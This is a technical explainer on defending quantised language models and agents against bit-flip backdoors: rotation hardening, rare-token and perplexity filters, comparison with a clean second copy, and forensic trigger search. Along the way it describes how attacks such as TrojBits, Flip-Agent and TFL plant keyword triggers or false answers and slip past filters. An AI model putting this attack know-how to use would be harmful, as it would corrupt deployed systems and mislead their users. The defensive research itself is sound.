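Some activations are far larger than the rest. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) examined a layer of OPT-125M, a small language model. One channel (a fixed position in the list of activations) reached about 6, while the surrounding ones mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Flipping the top bit of one weight attached to this channel raised the model's perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. In Llama 2 7B, one flip at a similar place raised perplexity from 5 to about 21,800.

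Their defence mixes the channels so that no single weight is attached to such a large activation. Suppose a layer receives the activations 6 and 0.2 and has the weights 0.05 and 0.03:

6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.306

The method replaces each pair of numbers *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Applied to both pairs, this gives activations of about 4.38 and 4.10 and weights of about 0.0566 and 0.0141:

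4.38 × 0.0566 + 4.10 × 0.0141 ≈ 0.306

The result is the same because the transformation is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Suppose a flip changes one weight by 1.28, which is the effect of flipping the top bit when the scale factor is 0.01. Before the rotation, the error is 7.68 if the flip hits the weight that multiplies the 6, and 0.26 if it hits the other one. After the rotation, the error is about 5.6 or 5.2, depending on which weight is hit.

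Mixing only two channels reduces the worst error by about a quarter, but a flip that used to be harmless now causes a substantial error. The method becomes useful when it mixes many channels, because spreading one activation evenly over *n* channels divides its size by √*n*. Over 512 channels, an activation of 6 contributes about 0.27 to each, and the same flip turns that into an error of about 0.34. Liu and Chen point out that contributions from several channels can still add up at one position, so 0.34 isn't a strict limit on the total error.

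To prepare a model, the researchers run it on 128 passages of ordinary text and record the largest activation in each channel. The rotation mixes the channels with the most extreme values the most. They apply it to the weights once, quantise the weights again to 8 bits and save them. The activations need the matching rotation every time the model runs, but the model needs no retraining.

### How well hardening the linear layers works

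Liu and Chen compared their method with *Forget and Rewire*, an earlier defence by Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024). The earlier defence finds the most and least important connections in each linear layer, drops some of the unimportant ones and reuses them to share the work of the important ones. In its inventors' tests, it reduced the success of attacks on accuracy by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2 and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. It increased running time by up to 4.5 per cent and storage by up to 9.3 per cent.

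The comparison also included QuaRot, a rotation method designed to make quantisation more accurate, not to resist bit flips. For each defended model, a search program looked for the most damaging flips, up to 100, and Liu and Chen recorded the number of flips at which perplexity first exceeded 100. The flip counts below cover eight language models, and the running times come from four of them on an H200 accelerator.

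| Defence | Flips before perplexity exceeded 100 | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | None | None |
| Forget and Rewire | At most 46 | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| QuaRot | 40 to over 100 | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to over 100 | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

With Rotated Robustness, six of the eight models stayed below the limit for all 100 flips. The method added less than 0.6 per cent to storage. In a separate test with huge numbers of random flips, four protected models each completed 1,000 trials without failing, while unprotected Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4 per cent of its trials.

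Liu and Chen measured much longer running times for Forget and Rewire than its inventors reported. They had to write their own version for large models on a graphics card, and they warn that their times don't reproduce the original measurements. They also had less reason to optimise it because they invented a competing method.

QuaRot did about as well as Rotated Robustness on the five larger models but worse on the three smallest. An operator who uses a rotated model to save memory may therefore already have most of this protection.

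Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows exactly how the rotation works and wants to recreate one of the original single-bit faults. Doing so took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips, far too many for Rowhammer. They acknowledge that this result doesn't rule out a different attack that needs fewer flips.

Liu and Chen's results leave two large gaps for keyword backdoors. First, they protect only the 8-bit weights of linear layers. They exclude scale factors, normalisation weights and the embedding table, citing *TrojBits* as an example of an attack on the table. Second, they measure whether the model collapses, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working and looks for flips that matter only when the trigger appears. Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation makes such flips harder to find.

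Extending the rotation to the embedding table would probably not help much. The rotation works by keeping large activations from magnifying a changed weight, but the model looks up an embedding by copying a row, without any multiplication. Rotating the table would spread the attacker's change over more numbers without making it smaller overall. This is an inference from the mathematics, not a reported result.

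Rotation could still hinder an attacker who plans from a public model, because it changes nearly all the weights in the linear layers. The method uses a random seed to flip the signs of some channels, so the attacker wouldn't know the deployed weights exactly if the operator kept the seed secret. Liu and Chen don't test this either, since even their less informed targeted attacker can read the deployed weights.

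### Low-bit weights and other older methods

Researchers have long regarded quantisation as a partial defence because it limits how far one flip can move a weight. In *SBFA* (2025), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan found that a single flip was typically enough to wreck language models stored in a 16-bit floating-point format, which lacks that limit. Larger models were not reliably safer.

But a quantised model still contains some high-precision numbers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that published versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 keep their normalisation weights, which rescale activations between layers, as 32-bit numbers. In image and audio classifiers, a random flip in a typical 32-bit bias (a number added to a layer's output) caused a squared change in the final scores 65 to 12,000 times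 as large as a flip in a typical block of 8-bit weights did. When an attacker placed flips ideally in these small high-precision parts, each of the ten models tested, including four language models, fell to the accuracy of guessing in at least 81.5 per cent of runs.

Another older defence, limiting the range of the activations, made no difference to this attack on six classifiers. Quantised models already cut off activations at almost the same limits. The attack destroys accuracy rather than planting a backdoor, and a bias would be poorly suited to a backdoor because it affects every input. The attack still shows that a defence can protect over 90 per cent of a model's bits and miss the ones that matter most.

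An operator could also limit the weights themselves. Flipping the top bit of a weight in the row for "cf" often produces a value far outside the row's normal range, and a program could reduce it to the largest value the row originally held. This might weaken a keyword backdoor, but it is untested, and an attacker could choose flips that keep the values within the limit. It would also require storing a limit for every row, and a checksum of similar size would detect changes within the range too.

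Other methods change how the model learns or gives its answer. Two of them address loss of accuracy. Chen (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, reduced the damage from bit errors in BERT and GPT-2 by protecting the exponent bits of floating-point weights and adding fine-tuning. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (2026) describes a training method meant to make a model less sensitive to flipped bits.

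*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the success of attacks with a chosen target on image classifiers by a factor of 5 to 10. It adds classifiers at several depths in the model and picks among them at random, so an attacker can't be sure that an input will reach the altered layer. This is less promising against a keyword backdoor in the embedding table, because all of those classifiers would depend on the same altered row.

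### When one flip is enough

Many of these methods try to increase the number of flips an attacker needs. This makes sense when a backdoor takes ten or a hundred flips, since each one has to land on a suitable weak cell. The reasoning can fail against OneFlip, which needs only one flip. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed OneFlip in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* for image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights, and Roy and colleagues later tested it on three memory modules.

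Such a weight consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, which give the value

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

For a weight of 0.75, the exponent is 126 and the mantissa is 0.5. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes 126 to 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit would give about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would break the model. Flipping the second-highest mantissa bit would give only 0.875, which is usually too small a change to be useful to an attacker.

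Doubling one weight hardly affects how a model classifies ordinary images. Li and colleagues choose the flip first and then design a faint image pattern that strongly activates the changed weight, whereas earlier attackers chose the trigger first and then looked for suitable flips. In their illustration, the pattern raises the activation from 0.1 to 10, so the weight contributes 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen class. Attack success averaged 99.6 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

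Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't remove this threat. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents SOLEFLIP, a similar attack on quantised image classifiers, with an average success rate of 98.9 per cent.

Li and colleagues needed only one flip for their image backdoor, but a keyword backdoor may need more. They can adjust every pixel of their trigger to suit the changed weight, while an attacker who uses a word has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. It's possible that no single token activates the right weight strongly enough. Combinations of words would give more choice but be more conspicuous. Roy and colleagues also found that on real memory, OneFlip's collateral flips reduced accuracy. Still, a hardening method tested only against attackers with a fixed trigger may look stronger than it is.

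### Fine-tuning as a defence

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it should disrupt an attack planned using the old ones. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers for five more rounds on the original data, then let the attacker adapt by trying other exponent bits of the same weight. They tested every combination of weight and trigger they had prepared.

| Image data set | Trigger alone, no flip | Average after fine-tuning | Best combination after fine-tuning |
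|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.26% | 13.29% | 99.88% |
| GTSRB | 4.57% | 5.23% | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.36% | 1.40% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 0.65% | 2.15% | 98.89% |

The figures are attack success rates, and the first column is for the models before fine-tuning. On average, fine-tuning left the flip with little effect, since the trigger alone succeeded about as often. But on every data set, at least one combination still worked almost perfectly.

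How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can get the fine-tuned weights. An attacker who has them can test all the combinations in private and use the best one. Otherwise, the attacker would have to try combinations on the running service, where each attempt would need a weak memory cell in the right place and would leave another changed weight that an integrity check could find. Keeping the fine-tuned model private therefore seems worthwhile, though Li and colleagues don't measure how many attempts an attacker without the weights would need.

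Fine-tuning offers much less protection against a keyword backdoor. The TrojBits attack already accounts for it by using rare words, whose embedding rows hardly change. A small change wouldn't help much either. If fine-tuning moves an 8-bit weight from 5 to 6, flipping its top bit gives −122 instead of −123. To disrupt the attack, the operator would have to change the rows substantially and then check that the model still handles the words correctly.

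The attack on high-precision parts by Abumandour and colleagues doesn't need the weights' values. They kept fine-tuning six classifiers for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits in each. Four classifiers fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two fell from over 94 per cent to averages of 16.4 and 24.6 per cent.

### Scale factors as a separate target

Many quantised weights share one scale factor, so a single flip in the factor changes all of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, used this to plant backdoors in vision transformers, image classifiers built similarly to language models. With 50 flips, their attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on all five designs they tested. It needed between an eighth and a twentieth as many flips as the best earlier attack.

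The effect on a keyword backdoor depends on how the embedding table stores its scale factors. If the whole table shares one factor, a flip there changes every word, and the operator will probably notice. If each row has its own factor, a flip in the one for "cf" changes that entire row but doesn't affect text without "cf". The attacker would have only crude control, because the flip scales all the numbers in the row together or reverses their signs. It is an open question whether that is enough for a backdoor, but the attacker can try it with a single flip.

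Scale factors take up little space, so they are easy to protect. In a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the 8-bit weights take up 16 MB, and one 32-bit factor per output adds 16 KB, or about 0.1 per cent. An operator could keep three copies of each factor and use the value that at least two of them share. For the embedding table, it is simpler to include each row's factor in that row's checksum. A checksum that covered only the integers would miss a flip in the factor.

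## Screening inputs for rare tokens

An operator can stop a keyword backdoor by detecting the keyword in the input, even if the altered weights are still in memory. Several filters can find a trigger that looks out of place, such as a stray "cf" in a film review. They also flag many harmless inputs, and they would miss the ordinary words that some recent attacks use as triggers.

### Counting how often tokens occur

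The simplest filter counts how often each token occurs in a large body of text, then flags any input that contains a token below a chosen frequency, such as one occurrence per million tokens. The counts for BERT's vocabulary take about 120 KB, and checking an input requires only one lookup per token, so the filter adds almost nothing to the running time.

A TrojBits trigger has to be rare in the victim's training text, but not necessarily elsewhere. The name "mohammad", which Al Ghanim and colleagues tried as a trigger, is common in general English but may be rare in a particular training set. It seems safest to count tokens in both the training text and general English, and to flag those that are rare in either.

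The operator also has to consider input length when setting the threshold. If tokens below the threshold make up a share *s* of ordinary text, an input of *n* tokens has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* of containing at least one. When *s* is one in 20,000, the filter flags about 1 per cent of 200-token inputs and 5 per cent of 1,000-token inputs. The real figures may be lower because rare words tend to occur together, but the filter will still flag long inputs more often.

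### Why the filter must check tokens

A trigger can be hidden inside a name, as "mn" is in "Mnassar". BERT's tokeniser splits this name into "mn", "##ass" and "##ar", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The model uses the same embedding row for this "mn" as it does when "mn" stands alone.

A filter that works on tokens finds the "mn" in "mnassar" directly. A filter that works on whole words would probably have no entry for "mnassar", so it would have to either flag every unknown name or let them all through.

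The filter has to convert text to tokens exactly as the model does. The version of BERT in the TrojBits study lowercases its input, so "MN" and "Mn" lead to the same embedding row as "mn". A filter that skipped this step, or used a different tokeniser, would check tokens that the model never reads. The filter should also count "mn" at the start of a word separately from the same letters later in a word, because BERT gives them different tokens and rows.

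A rare token such as "Mnassar" could be an attacker's trigger or a customer's name, so a filter has to consider the surrounding words to tell which it is.

### Perplexity filters

ONION, which Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2021, removes each word in turn and measures how much more expected the remaining text becomes. It uses a separate language model to calculate perplexity. For a text of *N* words, this is

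perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*_N)^(1/*N*)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the language model gives to the first word, *p*₂ the probability it gives to the second word after reading the first, and so on. The score for a word is

score = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without the word

ONION deletes any word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the protected model.

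Suppose the language model gives the six words of the film review "This film is cf very dull" probabilities of 1/20, 1/20, 1/4, 1/1,000,000, 1/50 and 1/20. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 108. Removing a word can also change the probability of the next word, because it now follows a different word. Suppose "very" has a probability of 1/10 directly after "is", and "dull" has a probability of 1/200 directly after "cf".

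| Word removed | Perplexity of the remaining text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 13 | 95 |
| dull | 152 | −44 |
| very | 200 | −92 |

Only "cf" has a positive score. Removing either of the other words makes the text less expected on average, because "cf" then makes up a larger share of the text. With a threshold of 50, ONION would delete "cf" and the classifier would receive "This film is very dull".

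Two copies of the trigger can defeat this calculation. If the review contains "cf cf", a language model gives the second copy a much higher probability than the first because it is a repetition. If that probability is 1/10, the perplexity of the whole text is about 77. Removing one copy raises it to 108, which gives a score of −31, so ONION would leave both in place. This weakness is relevant to the attack by Al Ghanim and colleagues, who inserted their trigger several times in two of their three tasks. Removing all copies of a token together would be a sensible change, though it is apparently untested against this attack. The perplexity would then fall from 77 to 13, giving a score of 64.

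Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT and an older text classifier against five backdoor attacks. They reported that it greatly reduced attack success with little loss of accuracy. ONION requires more computation than counting tokens, since a 200-word input needs 201 perplexity calculations, but a graphics card can do many of them at once.

A newer test gives some idea of how often ONION removes words that aren't triggers. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into Gemma-3-4B, a generative model with about 4 billion weights. The trigger was an input length of about 90 tokens or more. The texts contained no inserted word, so every deletion was a false alarm.

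| Fall in perplexity needed to delete a word | Average tokens deleted from a 100-token text | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 10.1 | 90.5% |

Attack success fell slightly because the deletions made some texts too short to set off the backdoor. The test therefore doesn't measure how well ONION catches "cf", but it does show that a strict threshold can remove a tenth of an ordinary text. That loss may be tolerable for a classifier, but it would be a serious problem for a chatbot that has to follow detailed instructions.

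### Changing the text around a trigger

STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, mixes each input with random clean material and examines the model's output on the mixtures. A classifier should usually become less certain when a negative review is mixed with parts of other reviews. But if every mixture still contains the trigger "cf", a backdoored model should keep giving the attacker's label with high confidence.

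STRIP measures this confidence by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability that the model gives answer *j*. For a classifier with two labels, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08. STRIP flags an input if the average entropy of its mixtures is unusually low. In their original tests on images, Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP missed fewer than 1 per cent of triggered inputs while wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of clean ones.

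Wen and colleagues applied STRIP to their Gemma backdoor, which is triggered by input length. They made 15 mixtures of each input, each about 60 tokens longer than the original, and measured the entropy of the first token in the answer. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the average entropy was 0.98 in a clean model and 1.04 in the backdoored one, so STRIP could not tell them apart. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the average was 0.79 in the clean model and 0.01 in the backdoored one, where the added text itself set off the backdoor by pushing the inputs well past the trigger length.

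With a keyword, added text could have the opposite effect. Al Ghanim and colleagues repeated their trigger because the length of a text can affect the attack's strength. Another 60 tokens might therefore weaken a single "cf" until it no longer controls the label, and the mixtures would look clean. An operator could avoid this by replacing parts of the input without changing its length. No published work seems to have tested either effect on a bit-flip backdoor.

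Robustness-aware perturbation (RAP), which Wenkai Yang and colleagues published in 2021 for text classifiers, needs only one extra run of the model. The operator picks a secret rare word and adjusts its embedding row until inserting the word into clean texts lowers the probability of a protected label by a set amount, for example from 0.95 to 0.75. In a text with a trigger, the backdoor should largely outweigh the inserted word, so the probability might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97. RAP flags texts in which the probability falls too little. Yang and colleagues reported that RAP detected such texts better than ONION and STRIP did and needed much less computing.

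RAP is fairly well suited to defending classifiers against bit flips, because the operator can adjust the secret word and set the threshold on a clean model before deployment. But it protects one label at a time, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a chatbot, whose answers have no fixed labels.

### False alarms

Strings that look meaningless in a film review can be normal elsewhere. "MB" stands for megabytes, "cf." means "compare" in academic writing, and "Mn" is the chemical symbol for manganese. Program code contains many short variable names. Typing errors also cause false alarms, because the tokeniser breaks a misspelt word into pieces that are rare in correct text.

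Frequency and perplexity filters may work worst for people who write in minority languages. A tokeniser built mostly from English text cuts a language such as Welsh into many short pieces, and a language model trained mostly on English assigns those pieces low probability. Both filters could then flag nearly every message from these users. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each language and type of text, since an overall average would hide the problem. Basing token counts on Welsh text would help Welsh users, if the operator has enough of it.

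Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 10 contain the trigger. A filter detects 95 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. In general, if *b* is the share of prompts with a trigger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

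*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000. Frequency filters and perplexity filters tend to flag the same unusual names and spellings, so combining them would help less than it might seem.

A rare-token filter is still useful to an operator who can respond to each flagged prompt with little effort and no harm to users. It flags about 10,000 of every million prompts, including nearly all of those that contain a trigger. An operator who plans to block every flagged prompt, or have staff read them all, will probably turn the filter off within a week.

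### Triggers made of ordinary words

Rare trigger words suit an attacker who changes only the embedding table, but one who changes other layers can also use common words, because those layers process every input and can respond to any word.

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, tested common words as triggers in models that generate both text and images. They planted the backdoors through training, not by flipping bits. In one case, the word "proud" in a request led the model to add a rainbow flag to the picture, and in another, "tasty" led to McDonald's branding. They also tried replacing every Latin "o" in a prompt with the Greek omicron, which looks identical.

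In tests of image generation on two models, the common-word triggers produced the attacker's chosen content in 52.5 per cent of cases on average, and the Greek letter did so in 57.8 per cent. Without a trigger, the content appeared in at most 3.2 per cent of images. An attacker therefore lost only a little reliability by choosing an ordinary word.

Braun and colleagues ran four prompt scanners on 100 clean prompts and 100 triggered prompts for each type of trigger. Two of the scanners, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a component of the LLM Guard toolkit, look for attempts to override a model's instructions, and they flagged almost nothing. The third looks for invisible characters and found none, since an omicron is a visible letter. The fourth detects gibberish and flagged 70 per cent of prompts with the omicron, but only 4 to 6 per cent of those with an inserted common word.

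These results are not surprising, because none of the four scanners was built to find backdoor triggers. The researchers did not run ONION or a frequency filter on these prompts, though neither would be likely to flag "proud" or "tasty". The Greek letter is easier to catch, because a simple rule could flag any word that mixes Latin and Greek letters, with exceptions for units such as "μm".

The gibberish detector flagged none of the 100 clean prompts, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would also flag none in about one such test in 20. A 3 per cent rate would mean 30,000 false alarms on a million clean prompts. To know whether a filter is usable, an operator needs to test it on many thousands of clean prompts.

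Ordinary words also work as triggers in simulated bit-flip attacks. Flip-Agent (Wang et al., March 2026) attacks agents, which are language models that complete a task in several steps and use outside tools. The attacker can't edit what the user types, so the trigger has to be a word that appears naturally. In the main tests, an agent shopped on a simulated website, and the attacker wanted it to recommend a particular brand.

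The trigger word can appear in the user's request or in material the agent collects later, such as search results. In a third version, tested on a separate set of tasks, the attacker changes which tool the agent calls but not its final answer. Each version used up to 50 flips and was tested on six models with 8-bit weights.

| Version | Example | Attack success | Same result as the clean agent when no attack should occur |
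|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the user's request | "sneakers" leads to Adidas sneakers | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
| Trigger in a later step | "Adidas" in search results leads to an Adidas vendor | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| Choice of tool | The agent uses Alibaba instead of Walmart | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

For the tool attack, the last column also covers inputs with the trigger, because the attack is supposed to leave the final answer unchanged. Most of this column's figures for the two brand attacks are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests a small test set, so they are approximate.

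The attack through later steps succeeded less often because the trigger was a smaller part of the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, a later step's input could be more than seven times as long as the user's request. Even so, an operator who screens only user requests would miss this version of the attack, so the filter has to check everything the model reads, including web pages and tool results.

Wang and colleagues tested one defence, which protected the bits that the attack had ranked as most important, and assumed that the defender knew exactly which bits these were. With 100 of them protected, attack success in the first version was still 90.5 to 95.2 per cent, presumably because the search found other bits that worked nearly as well. They did not test an input filter, but "sneakers" is not a rare word in a request to a shopping agent, so a rarity filter would be unlikely to flag it.

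Some attacks don't need to add anything to a normal question. TFL, the February 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, makes a model give false answers chosen by the attacker when someone asks who the first American president was or which mountain is the world's highest. Its search favours bit flips that make the false answer more likely and avoids those that do too much damage on other material. In most tests it changed only the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for the next word.

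Plausible false answers took fewer bit flips to produce than unrelated ones. In a 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B, one flip made the model name William Henry Harrison, the ninth U.S. president, while making it answer with the unrelated name "Sakiko" took eight. Changing both answers took four flips with plausible names and 32 with unrelated ones.

Guo and colleagues tried protecting the output layer, but the attack then used other layers. The attack needed 17 bit flips instead of 3 in the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B, and 5 instead of 4 in the 16-bit version. They did not test an input filter, and the two questions contain nothing unusual that a filter could detect. Rewording a question before the model reads it might disrupt the attack, but they seem not to have tested that either.

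TFL appears to leave more traces than its inventors suggest. After the attack, the three 8-bit models answered 36 to 52 per cent of trivia questions correctly. The paper's main results don't include scores for the unattacked models, but the same models scored 61 to 71 per cent after the PrisonBreak attack. If these figures are comparable, TFL lowered scores by roughly 20 percentage points or more. An operator who regularly tested the model on factual questions would have a good chance of noticing the drop.

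The length backdoor in Gemma doesn't depend on the content of the text at all. Nobody seems to have planted such a backdoor by flipping bits. As a precaution, an operator of a BERT model should extend the row checksums to the model's table of position embeddings, which has a row for each place in the input. Only long texts use the later rows, so tests on short texts would miss a change there.

A rarity filter therefore protects mainly against a change to the embedding row of a rare word. The filter is still worth having because this is the version of the attack that doesn't affect clean text. An attacker who avoids the filter by using a more common word such as "sneakers" has to change weights that many benign requests use, so the operator has other ways to notice the attack.

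### Responding to a flagged input

Blocking flagged prompts stops the trigger, but in the earlier example it would also reject about 10,000 harmless prompts to stop 9 or 10 triggered ones. A customer with a rare name, such as Mnassar, might never get an answer. Blocking makes sense only where unusual tokens are almost never legitimate, for example in a field that accepts a fixed set of product names.

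The operator could have another program rewrite the prompt in plain words before it reaches the model. This would probably remove a stray "cf", but the program might keep a trigger inside a name, since a faithful rewrite has to preserve names. It would also often keep a common word used as a trigger, such as "sneakers". Rewriting is a poor choice for a content filter because it may soften an insult, and the classifier would then score the milder version instead of the original message. If the rewriting program is a language model, its weights need protection too.

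Replacing only the suspicious token changes less of the text. The program could delete "cf" or substitute BERT's marker for an unknown word, so the model never reads the altered row. Unlike overwriting the embedding rows of rare words in advance, this affects only flagged inputs. But deleting "mn" from "Mnassar" leaves letters that begin with "ass", which an offensive-language filter may treat as an insult. Replacing the whole name avoids this. Changing a variable name in source code could also break the code or change its meaning.

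The most useful response to a rare token is to send the complete input to a second copy of the model and compare the answers. If bit flips have altered only one copy, a trigger should produce different answers. An unusual name or a typo should produce the same answer from both copies, and the user receives it after a short delay. This proposal follows from how bit-flip backdoors work, but there seems to be no published test of it on a keyword backdoor.

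In the base-rate example, the filter would send the second copy about 10,000 prompts, including nine or ten with the trigger. This would add roughly 1 per cent to the model's work if flagged prompts are of average length. At the TrojBits attack's success rate on BERT and SST2, the two copies would probably label eight or nine of the triggered prompts differently. The operator would have to examine a handful of disagreements instead of 10,000 alarms.

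The second copy must be out of the attacker's reach, preferably on a separate machine with no other tenants. The operator should load it from a verified file, because copying the weights from the running model would also copy the flipped bits. A second copy can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file, since both models would then give the attacker's answer.

For a classifier, the operator can compare the labels and their probabilities. Different processors may round numbers differently, so a borderline text could occasionally get different labels without any attack. Allowing for small differences in probability avoids most of these false alarms.

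Generated text is harder to compare, because many services choose words partly at random and two clean copies can give different answers. The clean second copy can instead read the prompt and the first copy's answer and calculate how likely each token was. This takes one pass through the text, much less time than writing a new answer. If the first copy gives the first president's first name as "William" and the clean copy assigns that token an extremely low probability, the answer is worth checking. For an agent, the operator must also compare the tool calls, because Flip-Agent can redirect a purchase to another shop without changing the final recommendation.

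It is important to send the whole input, because the suspicious word may not set off the backdoor in a short test sentence. Wen and colleagues also trained a backdoor that activated only when the text contained "cf" and was long enough.

The operator should also send a random sample of unflagged prompts to the second copy. Suppose the trigger is "sneakers" and it appears in 1,000 of a million prompts. A random sample of 1 per cent would include about ten of them, and most of those ten would give different results if the attack works as often as Flip-Agent did on user requests. Random sampling can't replace the filter, though, because if a keyword appeared in only ten prompts per million, the sample would catch it about once in every ten million prompts. Together, the filter and the sample cover both rare and common triggers and add about 2 per cent to the computing.

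The operator can hold each checked answer until the comparison finishes, or release it and compare later. Holding it prevents the attack but delays the user. Comparing later still reveals the backdoor but lets the first triggered messages through. If the copies clearly disagree, the operator should use the clean copy's answer, save the input, and immediately compare the suspect weights with their reference values.

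## Finding out which keyword is the trigger

An operator who finds altered weights can reload the model without knowing the keyword, but can use the keyword to identify which past requests set off the backdoor, who sent them and which answers were wrong. After a bit-flip attack, the operator can often find the keyword within minutes because a clean copy of the weights usually still exists. Researchers who study poisoned training rarely have such a copy, and their scanners rely mostly on traces that flipped bits probably wouldn't leave.

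### Comparing the embedding table with a clean copy

The operator copies the embedding table out of memory before anyone reloads or repairs the model. A program then compares the copy byte by byte with a clean table in the same quantised format.

Suppose the model is BERT with 8-bit weights, so that each row takes up 768 bytes. The program finds a difference at byte 9,934,084, counting from zero:

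9,934,084 ÷ 768 = 12,935, remainder 4

The changed weight is therefore in row 12,935. The tokeniser's vocabulary file gives the token for each row number, and in this example the token is "cf". The clean byte is 00000101, or 5, and the byte in memory is 10000101, or −123, so the top bit has flipped. At the end of the table, the program might print this list:

| Row | Token | Changed weights | Flipped bits |
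|---|---|---|---|
| 12,935 | cf | 64 | 141 |
| 12,938 | ledge | 1 | 1 |
| 21,406 | harbour | 1 | 1 |

The first row has as many flips as the TrojBits attack on SST2, and the two single flips look like accidental side effects of hammering. But the number of flips isn't proof, because one flip in a row's scale factor can change the whole row. The operator should insert each of the three tokens into 50 negative reviews and run them through both copies of the model, which takes only 300 runs. The trigger is the token that makes the altered copy classify the reviews as positive while the clean copy still classifies them as negative.

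An operator who already keeps a checksum for each row can skip the search, since the mismatches give the row numbers directly.

This comparison finds every trigger that works through the embedding table, because such a backdoor needs a changed row and the program checks every row. The operator doesn't have to set off the backdoor to find the row, so it doesn't matter how rare the keyword is, or whether the attacker has to type it five times or combine it with a second word. One exception is a flip in a scale factor shared by the whole table, which changes every row, so the comparison can't identify the keyword. As with any check of the weights, the result can't be trusted if the attacker controls the machine.

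The comparison identifies a token, which may be only part of the word the attacker typed, such as "mn" in "Mnassar". The operator should therefore search the stored requests by token, not by whole word.

### When the flips are in other layers

A list of changed weights in a linear layer doesn't show which keyword the attacker chose. An entry might be row 210, column 400 of the seventh layer. That column belongs to one channel, and every token that passes through the layer has some value in that channel, so the changed weight affects all words to some degree.

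The output layer is slightly more informative. In models with a separate output table, a changed row may identify a word the attacker wants the model to write, but that word isn't the trigger.

With a clean copy, the operator can instead find the trigger from stored requests. The operator runs them through both copies and picks out those where the answers differ most. Suppose one is "Find me sneakers under 80 dollars". The program deletes each word in turn and runs both copies again. If their answers agree only when "sneakers" is missing, that word is probably the trigger. If the backdoor needs two keywords, deleting either one should restore agreement, so the method would find both. If a keyword is repeated, the program has to delete every occurrence together.

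This search should work, given how the backdoor operates, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. It can find the trigger only if someone has already used it and the operator kept the request. Otherwise the operator has to try possible keywords.

### When there is no exact clean copy

The operator may not trust the stored file, for example because the attacker also reached the host computer. If the model was fine-tuned from a public one, the public version can still serve as a rough reference. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding rows of rare words, so a rare word whose row differs greatly from the public version is a possible trigger.

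*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes an earlier method, E-PUR, that uses this idea against poisoned training. E-PUR measures how far each of BERT's rows has moved from the public model and divides the distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. The method should also work on flipped bits, since flipping high-order bits moves a row a long way, but this has not been tested. The operator would have to quantise the public table with the same scale factors, or rounding differences would appear in every row.

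Embedding triggers also work in models much larger than classifiers like BERT. Khilar also cites TrojFM, an attack that planted a backdoor in Llama 3 8B by training only the trigger tokens' embedding rows, with a success rate of 93.5 to 98.3 per cent. TrojFM trained those rows freely instead of flipping bits, but its result suggests that the embedding rows of large generative models are worth checking too.

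### Trying every token in the vocabulary

An operator with no reference at all can insert each token into a set of neutral texts and look for one with an unusually large effect. For a classifier, the effect of token *k* on a label is

shift(*k*) = average of [probability of the label with *k* inserted − probability without *k*]

over all the texts. Most tokens should have a shift near zero. A token that pushes nearly every text towards the same label is a candidate.

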